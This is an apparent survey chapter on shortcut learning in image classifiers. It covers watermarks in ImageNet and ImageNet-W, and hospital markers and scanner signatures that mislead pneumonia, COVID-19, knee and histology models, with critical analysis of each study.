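Tinauer and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning caused by preprocessing. Their case is less clear than the aeroplane case because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains real information about the disease. Skull-stripping may have made a legitimate sign easier to detect as well as adding an artificial edge. Tinauer and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test how sensitive a model is to changes in preprocessing before clinical use. For the aeroplanes, such a test required only the existing photographs and a few other ways of padding them.

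## Chinese-character watermarks in ImageNet classes

The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class. Its creators collected candidate pictures by entering each class name and its synonyms into image search engines. They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, and then paid online workers to confirm that the pictures showed the right object.

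This check removes pictures of the wrong thing but not pictures with artifacts, because a photograph of a cardboard box with a company name across the middle still shows a cardboard box. A web search for a product tends to return sellers' photographs, and sellers often stamp their names on them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training pictures in the class "carton" have a central watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or of a contact person at the factory. They conjecture that the class inherited the watermark from web pictures, where cartons and such watermarks occur together.

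None of the 50 validation pictures of cartons has the watermark, whereas the artifact in PASCAL VOC's horse pictures also appears in the test set. If one in ten training pictures of cartons had the watermark, a random sample of 50 would miss it only about once in 200 tries, so the validation pictures may come from somewhat different sources. ResNet-50, a widely used deep network, recognises 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. Anyone who looked at the classes separately could have seen this low score, but it could also simply mean that cartons are hard to recognise.

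### Scoring a thousand classes

Lapuschkin and colleagues could rank the twenty PASCAL VOC categories by inspecting the eigenvalues that SpRAy produced for each. This is impractical for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Anders, Weber and colleagues extended SpRAy in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* with a score that can be computed automatically for every class.

The eigenvectors from SpRAy give each relevance map a short list of coordinates, and similar maps get similar coordinates. Anders and colleagues group these coordinates into clusters in several different ways. They score each grouping with Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard technique that compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. Let $x_i$ be the coordinates of map $i$, $\mu_k$ the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ the mean of all the maps. The two quantities are

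$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

The method looks for the directions in which $S^{(b)}$ is largest relative to $S^{(w)}$. Suppose each map has a single coordinate and four maps lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10. Splitting them into the lower two and the upper two gives $S^{(b)} = 40.5$ between clusters and $S^{(w)} = 1$ within them, a ratio of 40.5. For maps at 0, 4, 6 and 10, the same split gives 18 and 16, a ratio of about 1.1. The score for a class, $\tau$, is the average over all the groupings. A high $\tau$ indicates that the network recognises some pictures of a class in a noticeably different way from the rest.

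Anders and colleagues also tried looking for odd pictures in the network's internal activations instead of in relevance maps. They used a method that other researchers had designed to detect backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training pictures along with false labels. They added a tiny grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In a second version, they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes.

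They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen patched picture above a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor but barely above 0.5 for the patch on real aeroplanes. A frog labelled "aeroplane" is an obvious outlier, whereas a patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane to the network.

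### How well the score works

Anders and colleagues first tested $\tau$ on handwritten digits. They trained a separate network for each of the ten digits, after giving 20% of that digit's images a distinctive colour. The relevance maps of coloured and white images separated clearly for six digits, and $\tau$ was high for all six. The networks for 2 and 4 had hardly learned the colour, so there was little for $\tau$ to detect. $\tau$ failed for the digit 8, where it was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. For the digit 1, $\tau$ was high although colour confused the network comparatively little.

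They then computed $\tau$ for the ImageNet classes, using relevance maps from VGG16, and inspected 103 classes by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They judged whether each class contained a likely artifact shortcut, then calculated how well $\tau$ ranked the classes with one above those without. The AUC was high among the top 20 and close to chance in the other two groups. They conclude that a high $\tau$ is an excellent indicator of a shortcut, but that a low one doesn't rule one out.

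The evidence for the positive half of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The AUC within the top 20 shows that $\tau$ puts those classes in a sensible order, but not how many of them have a shortcut, so a count for each group would have been more informative. The random group covers the whole range of scores, so a generally reliable $\tau$ should have ranked its 63 classes well too, although the estimate is noisy because few of them contained a shortcut. The researchers also labelled the classes by their own judgement, which they describe as subjective. The score is probably best used to choose which classes to inspect first.

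### What the clusters contained

Several of the clusters that Anders and colleagues inspected came from product photography:

- "Carton" had two watermarks, the Chinese characters across the centre and a small mark in Latin letters at the bottom right. The small one is an Alibaba watermark, which also appears in many other classes.
- "Garbage truck" had a group of pictures with the same watermark at the bottom left.
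- "Mountain bike" had a group with a distinctive grey border and a watermark.
- "Laptop" had a large cluster showing what is essentially one picture, a laptop rendered from the same angle on a white background with different patterns on its lid.

Other clusters came from objects or people in the scene. In "stole", the network responded to the heads of shop mannequins, and in "swimming trunks" to bare male torsos. The torsos were only the third most distinct of 32 clusters, behind two clusters of valid pictures of swimming trunks, so the most distinct cluster is not necessarily the suspicious one. The torsos stood out most in maps of an intermediate layer of the network, whereas the grey border and the laptops stood out most in maps of the input pixels. Anders and colleagues suggest that complex artifacts separate best in deeper layers, so searching only pixel maps could miss some.

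To test whether the marks influenced predictions, they pasted each one into all the validation pictures of a 100-class subset. The Chinese characters had an obvious effect, as a copy of the network trained to ignore them did clearly better on the marked pictures than a copy without that training. The garbage-truck mark and the Alibaba mark changed accuracy only slightly.

The garbage-truck result surprised the researchers because the relevance maps had highlighted that mark strongly. The two findings are compatible because the mark can raise a score that is already high without being enough to make the classifier label a picture of a bird as a garbage truck. The researchers suggest that training often cropped out the Alibaba mark, since it is small and sits in a corner.

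### ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues built a much larger insertion test, called ImageNet-W. They overlaid the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times to make six characters, in half-transparent white across the middle of every image in the ImageNet validation set.

Their two main measures are the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes and the change in accuracy on cartons alone, where the mark should help a network that relies on it. They also report how much the average probability of "carton" rises over all the pictures, only one in a thousand of which shows a carton. The table shows some of their 19 models. ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into square patches and learns which patches to combine.

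| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy without mark (%) | Change with mark (points) | Change on cartons (points) | Rise in probability of "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +32 | 3.74 |
| RegNet (SEER) | 1 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 | 1.20 |
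| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG) | 3.6 billion from Instagram, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web collection | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion web pictures | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |
| Average of all 19 | | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 | 1.74 |

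The watermark affects ResNet-50 the most. It lowers the model's overall accuracy to 49.4% but raises its accuracy on the 50 carton pictures from 48% to 88%. The average probability the model gives to "carton" rises from 0.07% to 7.6%, and it relabels a picture of a goldfish as a carton.

However, most of the lost accuracy has little to do with the "carton" class. If the watermark changed about 7.6% of predictions to "carton", and all of them had been correct before, that would explain less than a third of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop. For the smaller CLIP model, the probability of "carton" hardly changes, but accuracy still falls by 4.4 points. The watermark must therefore reduce accuracy in other ways too. It covers part of the object, and it may also push predictions towards other classes.

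Li and colleagues also tried other text on ResNet-50. The English word "shortcut" lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and the first twelve letters of the alphabet by 5.5, so any line of text across the middle probably lowers it by around 6. Korean text lowered it by 12.3 points and Japanese by 2.7. Even in Chinese, the numbers one to six, which have much simpler characters, lowered it by only 6.1. The look of the characters therefore matters a great deal, since the drop ranges from 2.7 to 26.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude from such tests that the presence of a watermark matters and not its content, which is true in the sense that the network doesn't read the words. They chose the Chinese word for "shortcut" partly because it produced the larger drop and resembled the marks in the training pictures, so the headline figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical watermark.

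For the strongest models, a drop of 3 or 4 points is about what ordinary interference from text might cause, so it isn't good evidence of an artifact shortcut on its own. The gain on cartons is better evidence, because covering part of a picture should not make the object in it easier to recognise.

### Classes other than "carton"

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for the other classes that respond to watermarks. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet pictures and discarded two that already had Chinese watermarks, leaving 998. They made four copies of this set and added a random string of seven symbols at a random position in each picture. The symbols were Chinese characters in one copy, Latin letters in another, Hindi characters in the third and Arabic numerals in the fourth. The characters and letters came from the twenty most common in each script. Random strings and positions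 make it unlikely that a network responds to one particular word or place.

They ran the pictures through 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet, an early deep network, to vision transformers. For each class they asked how well its score alone distinguishes marked pictures from unmarked ones. The measure is again the AUC:

$$A = P\big(s(x_{\text{marked}}) > s(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score for the class, and the two pictures are chosen at random from the marked and clean sets. If the mark has no effect, $A$ is 0.5. A value near 1 means the mark reliably raises the score, and a value near 0 means it reliably lowers it. Because both extremes indicate sensitivity to the mark, Bykov and colleagues also use $d = \max(A, 1 - A)$.

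A high AUC is quite hard to reach because the measure compares different pictures, whose scores vary even without the mark. If the scores for a class follow a bell curve and the mark shifts them all by the same amount, an AUC of 0.95 requires a shift of about 2.3 standard deviations. A high AUC means that the mark's effect is larger than most of the normal variation between pictures. But it does not show that the prediction changes, because the score for "safe" could rise considerably on every marked picture and still remain below the score for "goldfish".

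Chinese marks produced much higher AUCs than the other three scripts. The affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing, whereas the classes most sensitive to the other scripts were ones associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For some classes the Chinese marks consistently lowered the score, so their absence counted as evidence for the class. Nearly all the networks had some sensitive classes, and GoogLeNet had the most, with up to 285 of its 1,000.

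These findings probably explain part of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-W that is not due to images being misclassified as cartons. Sellers photograph monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, so these classes probably respond to Chinese watermarks because their training images also contained them. Counting the watermarks in each class would test this directly. Without such counts, the class scores could also be responding to the dense strokes of Chinese characters for some unrelated reason, although the weaker response to Hindi makes this less plausible.

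Bykov and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the layer that feeds the class scores. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had units there with $d$ above 0.95. This matters because developers often keep a pretrained network's layers and train only a new final layer for their own task. A network that sorts medical instruments or museum objects could therefore inherit a detector for Chinese text, and the new final layer could use it if the new pictures also had marks. Bykov and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out the most sensitive units before training the new layer.

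Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) found independent evidence of such units in another type of network. In *B-cos Networks*, they modified neurons to respond strongly only when the input closely matches the pattern in their weights. The computation behind any neuron then reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which they could display as a picture without LRP. Several neurons in a B-cos network trained on ImageNet responded preferentially to watermarks.

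### Larger models and more data

In the 2023 measurements, pretraining RegNet on a billion Instagram pictures, with the architecture unchanged, cut the overall drop from 14.1 to 6.5 points and the gain on cartons from 32 to 18. Among the largest vision transformers, the one that also learned from 3.6 billion Instagram pictures had almost the same overall drop as the one trained only on ImageNet (3.1 versus 3.5 points), but a smaller gain on cartons (18 versus 30).

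Increasing model size alone seems to help less. ViT-L/16 lost fewer points overall than the smaller ViT-B/32, but both gained 34 points on cartons, probably because both were trained on the same pictures, including the watermarked cartons. The larger network may recognise other objects well enough that the text doesn't change its prediction, while still treating the watermark as evidence of a carton.

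The carton measure is coarse because each class has only 50 validation pictures. One picture changes the score by 2 points, so CLIP's gains of 12 and 16 points differ by only two pictures. A model that already recognises 80% of unmarked cartons also cannot gain more than 20 points, however much it relies on the mark, so stronger models may seem to rely on it less partly because they have less room to gain.

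CLIP, which learned from web pictures and their captions, also relies on the shortcut. Li and colleagues tested it without any training on ImageNet, and its accuracy on cartons still rose 12 to 16 points when they added the watermark. They found that cartons often have watermarks in LAION, the public web collection used to train two of the CLIP models they tested. They describe this as the first real example of a shortcut in a training set of billions of pictures.

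More recent measurements are narrower. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, trained small vision transformers on ImageNet from scratch and tested them on ImageNet-W, among other benchmarks. They changed how the network weighs image patches so that it actively suppresses irrelevant ones, and report that this reduced reliance on shortcuts. Their ordinary transformers learned from the same watermarked carton images as the networks of ten years ago.

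Other studies add marks to the images artificially. *SwordBench* (2026) overlays English class names on pictures from ten ImageNet classes and trains on pictures that carry their own class name, to make the models more sensitive to the text. It covers three pretrained encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), but keeps only the combinations of text and class where accuracy falls sharply. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to rely on a stock-photo watermark added to pictures of birds, and correcting its reliance on the background made it rely more on the watermark.

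Experiments like these show that models trained with current methods still learn to use a watermark when it predicts the label. They don't show how strongly the largest current classifiers respond to the watermarks already in ImageNet. The 2023 results suggest that these classifiers respond less than ResNet-50 does but still respond, especially if they were trained on unfiltered web images.

### Whether a watermark detector is a fault

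Bykov and colleagues distinguish between the scripts. They treat the response to Chinese marks as Clever Hans behaviour because the classes that show it have no link to text. They do not apply that label to "web site" and "book jacket", because web pages and book covers normally contain text, and a network that ignored it would lose useful information.

The distinction is sensible, but it only concerns whether text is a reasonable cue for the class, not whether the network uses the cue properly. Text printed on a book jacket is a legitimate cue for "book jacket", but a photo agency's watermark across a picture of a fish is not. When Bykov and colleagues pasted their Latin letters at random positions on pictures of all kinds, the score for "book jacket" still tended to rise, which would not happen if the network could tell printed text from overlaid text.

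"Carton" is a less clear case. Cardboard boxes often have writing on them, so some response to text is justified. The watermark is an artifact, but its link with cartons may hold well beyond ImageNet. Böhle and colleagues note that a watermark can be informative if only some classes carry it. The mark could remain a useful clue to the type of seller when sorting product listings on a Chinese wholesale site, but it would be useless for counting boxes in a warehouse, where a caption across the camera image could cause false alarms.

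ImageNet-W measures the false alarms. As with the tagged horses, the watermarks may also do less visible harm, if the network learned little about cartons from the marked pictures. ResNet-50's 48% accuracy on unmarked cartons is consistent with this, but confirming it would require training a network without the marked pictures.

The class "jigsaw puzzle" shows that a pattern laid over a picture is not always a fault. Anders and colleagues included its pattern of interlocking pieces among their artifacts, and pasting it onto other pictures made the network's accuracy collapse. But they also note that in many training pictures the pattern is the only thing that defines the class. For example, only the outlines of the pieces distinguish a jigsaw puzzle of a panda from an ordinary photograph of one, so a network that ignored them would have to label the puzzle "panda".

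## Hospital markers and scanner signatures in medical images

Medical images contain clues to the hospital that made them, just as a watermark on a web photograph is a clue to the kind of seller who took it. Technicians taking a chest X-ray place a small metal token, often shaped like an L or an R, in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Some images also have burned-in text, such as the side or the type of scanner, which software has written into the pixels. The style of these markers varies between hospitals.

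Hospital markers can help a network guess the diagnosis, even though they have nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The network can use them to recognise the hospital, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have a given disease.

### Naming the hospital from an X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network run by Indiana University. They trained a deep network to identify which system an X-ray came from. On X-rays it had not seen, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%).

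The researchers then computed activation maps, a coarse kind of attribution map. The last layers of the network divide an image into 49 regions, and they calculated which hospital each region would indicate on its own. The corners gave especially strong evidence of the hospital, and on individual images the maps were brightest over the metal token.

But the network could identify NIH images without the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. This may overstate how widely the evidence is spread, because the network's values for one region also depend on pixels outside it. Still, a token in one corner is unlikely to account for so many regions. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals capture, process and compress their images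 could explain the rest.

A network could also distinguish departments within Mount Sinai. Among X-rays from portable machines, it correctly identified the department for all 5,805 test images from inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers found the reason only afterwards, by looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network that a hospital trains only for its own use could learn a shortcut.

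### How the hospital helps to predict pneumonia

In the Mount Sinai collection, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap is probably real, since most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling probably widened the gap, because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

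Suppose that a program ignores the picture and gives each X-ray its hospital's pneumonia rate as a score. Let $a$ be the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other images that do. All the rest come from NIH. The AUC is again the probability that a random image with pneumonia outranks a random image without it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b)$$

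The test set contained 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. With the rates above, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ about 0.20, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this program and measured an AUC of 0.861.

They also trained pneumonia-detection networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. The table gives each network's AUC on different test images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
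|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but within each hospital it was no better than a network trained there alone. Most of the apparent improvement came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients.

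The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 on the external test set from Indiana, much lower than its internal score of 0.931 but higher than either of the other networks achieved there. The drop therefore shows mainly that the internal score was misleading, not that training on both hospitals made the network worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

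To isolate the effect of disease rates, the researchers built five training sets, each with 20,000 patients drawn equally from the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on combined test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
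| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the network performed on the combined test set and, broadly, the worse it performed in Indiana. When the rates were equal, the two scores were almost the same. This is the best evidence in the paper for an artifact shortcut, because the collections were designed to differ only in disease rates. The differences between the Indiana scores are less certain because they are based on only 39 cases.

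A hospital shortcut does not always lower the AUC at a new hospital. If the network raised the score of every Indiana patient by the same amount, their ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. But the predicted probabilities would be wrong, which matters if doctors use them to decide whom to treat. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images was especially poorly calibrated on NIH images, where differences in its predicted risk corresponded to much smaller differences in the actual rate of pneumonia.

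### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

In the pneumonia data, each hospital had patients with and without the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on data with almost no such overlap, taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) to find out what such networks learn.

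Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from NIH with 408 from GitHub-COVID, a public collection that volunteers had assembled from scientific publications and websites. The NIH X-rays date from 1992 to 2015, before COVID-19 existed, while 312 of the GitHub-COVID X-rays show patients with the disease. By the formula above, a program that could only tell which collection an X-ray came from would have an AUC of 0.9996 over the whole dataset.

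The other dataset was meant to be fairer, since all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team published them. But the 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, and the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals at a different time.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia dataset had an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first dataset, even though both groups in the Valencia data came from a single region. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks trained on the first dataset lost roughly half of their advantage over chance, and those trained on the Valencia dataset lost roughly 60%.

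The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same difficulty, so an overly complex network was not the cause. The labels may also have meant different things, because images from publications probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, whereas a Valencia patient with a positive laboratory test might have had clear lungs. When the researchers counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, the external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, still far below the internal AUC of 0.973.

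### Attribution maps, generated images and edited markers

The external tests showed that the networks relied on something specific to each dataset, but not what it was. To find out, DeGrave and colleagues used an attribution method called Expected Gradients. It compares an image $x$ with many reference images $x'$, in this case training images without COVID-19, by gradually blending each one into $x$ and accumulating the gradient of the output $f$ along the way. The score of pixel $i$ is

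$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$, a random number between 0 and 1, sets the degree of blending. The map therefore explains how the output for one X-ray differs from the typical output for a negative one. As a check, the researchers replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest scores in each of 100 images, and the output changed significantly more than when they replaced the same number at random.

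The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the collection from publications. In one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm. The edges of the image also mattered, probably because patients' positions varied between the collections.

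The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones, to turn a negative X-ray into one that resembled the positive collection, and the reverse. Training also required that converting an image there and back restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generated images differed from the originals in how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but often also in their markers and the brightness at their borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the generated images to the new category.

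Generated images show how two collections differ, but a classifier may not use every difference. The researchers therefore also edited X-rays directly, in a version of the removal and insertion test. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and recorded the change in log odds, the logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
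|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much. The marker raised the odds for the negative patient from about one in a million to almost even. But none of the edits in the table changed the more likely answer, and each was made to a single image, so they show that markers can have a large effect but not how often markers decide a prediction.

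DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The external tests support about half of this claim. The rest depends on the networks having used shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's sex, which networks can recognise from an X-ray at any hospital. The published patient data suggest that sex could not have helped much. In both datasets, the share of women was about 8 percentage points lower in the positive collection than in the negative one. Sex alone would therefore give an AUC of only about 0.54. Using the direction of the X-ray beam would probably have lowered performance in the external tests, because images with the beam entering from the front were more common in the positive collection in Valencia (58% against 5%) but less common in the first dataset (26% against 40%). Other shortcuts, such as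 the position of the shoulders, may have carried over, but it is unclear how much of the remaining performance came from real signs of the disease.

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that every hospital in a study should contribute images both with and without the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) offers some support for more careful collection. Its detectors look for specific shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images. They found both differences in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues had found one of the three, from Valencia, problematic when they paired its positive images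 with negatives from elsewhere. How researchers combine images may therefore matter as much as who curates them, and a dataset that passes a test for sharpness and contrast could still have telltale markers.

### Hiding the lungs

A simple test for reliance on artifacts is to cover the part of the image that contains the disease. If a network still gives the right answer, it must be using something else. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) report in *All I Hear is Noise?* that Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays without affecting the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Jouaiti and Ma applied the same idea to speech recordings and found that, for several disorders, a classifier given only the silent parts did about as well as one given the whole recording.

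*Mask of Truth* (2025) compares several ways of covering images. The AUC on covered images gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but none for photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma. According to the study, attribution maps could also mislead in the eye images, because a network may focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature of it.

The interpretation of such a test depends on when the lungs are covered. If a network is trained on covered images and succeeds on them, the rest of the picture contains information about the label, but an ordinary network may not use it. Covering the lungs only at test time measures what an ordinary network uses, but the covered images look unlike its training data, so a drop in performance could have other causes. The shape of the cover also matters, because a black patch that follows the outline of the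 lungs preserves their size and shape, which may be medically informative, whereas a plain rectangle does not.

A good score on X-rays with the lungs hidden also does not prove that the network relies on a marker, because the heart, bones and any medical equipment are still visible. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube would identify treated patients at almost any hospital and so pass an external test, but it would miss emergency patients who have not been treated yet. *RoentMod* (2026), which generates modified chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, lists such devices as a known cause of them, along with hospital markers and patient characteristics such as age, sex and size.

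### Signatures that a reader would not see

Radiologists can see a metal token if they look for it, but other differences between clinics are too subtle to notice. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd task, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

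ZME Science gives the networks' accuracy as 63% for beans and 73% for beer. If these figures are accuracy, they are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients consumed each, since a program that always answered "yes" for beer would be right 73% of the time if 73% of the patients drank it. The researchers state that the results are not due to chance, but that knees contain no hidden information about beer or beans.

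*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, attributes these predictions to differences in X-ray equipment and in the markers of clinical sites. Patients at different clinics probably have different diets, so recognising the clinic would help a network predict what they drink. The researchers tried to remove these cues with only marginal success, because the networks found other patterns. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

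Some of the signal could come from anatomy rather than artifacts. Men and women differ in knee size and, on average, in how much beer they drink, so a network could predict beer drinking by estimating sex from the bones. That prediction would still have nothing to do with any effect of beer on knees. Attribution maps did not help to separate these possibilities. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the maps that accompanied the bean predictions as spurious.

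Pathology has the same problem. Laboratories cut tumour samples into thin slices, stain them with dyes and scan them, and each step varies from place to place. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021) examines slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of samples from many hospitals. Deep networks could easily identify which hospital had submitted a slide. They could still do so after the researchers standardised the colours, a common step that developers might expect to remove such differences.

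Survival, mutations and other features that researchers try to predict from the slides also varied considerably between hospitals. A network can therefore score well by recognising the hospital if the training and test slides both include samples from it. The study found that this biased the measured accuracy for survival, gene mutations and tumour stage. Networks could also infer patients' ethnicity from the hospital signature, so a prediction that seems to be based on the tumour could partly reflect which patients a hospital treats.

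The proposed solution is to keep all the slides from one hospital in the same group when dividing the data for training and testing. The difficulty is that the groups should still have similar proportions of each outcome. The study uses quadratic programming, a technique for minimising a sum of squares and products under constraints. One way to write the problem for $K$ groups is

$$\min_{x} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{c} \Big(\sum_s n_{sc}\, x_{sk} - \frac{N_c}{K}\Big)^2$$

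where $x_{sk}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ goes into group $k$ and 0 otherwise, $n_{sc}$ is the number of its patients with outcome $c$, and $N_c$ is the total number with that outcome. Each hospital must go into exactly one group. Suppose that four hospitals with 100 patients each have 40, 30, 20 and 10 patients with a mutation. Pairing the hospital with 40 with the one with 10, and the other two with each other, gives both groups 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without, and the sum is zero.

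This effectively turns part of the archive into an external test set. The resulting estimate of accuracy is more realistic, but the network can still learn the signatures of the hospitals it trains on.

### Brain scans and pretrained medical networks

Tinauer and colleagues studied skull-stripping in brain scans collected under a single research protocol but at several hospitals and on scanners from several manufacturers. They also converted whole-head scans to black and white. With the highest of three brightness thresholds, accuracy on these was 78.0%, about two thirds of the way from the accuracy on unaltered whole-head scans to the accuracy on skull-stripped ones. This threshold therefore gave much of the benefit of skull-stripping, perhaps because a high threshold also produces a sharp outline.

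Their statistical tests are less clear-cut than the averages. For each configuration, they trained up to 30 networks with different data splits and starting weights, and compared them with the networks trained on stripped scans. Only 120 of 600 comparisons showed a significant difference, and about 100 of these involved the other three kinds of whole-head scan. The relevance maps differed more consistently. The regions containing the top 10% of relevance overlapped by 15% to 17% between greyscale and black-and-white stripped scans, but by at most about 1% between stripped and whole-head scans. The networks evidently used different regions after stripping, even where accuracy was similar.

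Medical developers increasingly train small classifiers on the outputs of large pretrained networks, sometimes called foundation models. They run the same risk of inheriting shortcuts as developers who reuse ImageNet networks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) provides tools for detecting shortcuts in such outputs. The COVID-19 experiments offer some direct evidence that keeping the pretrained features fixed does not prevent this. One of DeGrave and colleagues' simpler models, a logistic regression on features from a network trained only on ImageNet, also failed to generalize to the other dataset. The network had not been trained on hospital markers paired with diagnoses, but its general-purpose features still contained enough information to distinguish the collections, and the logistic regression learned to use it.

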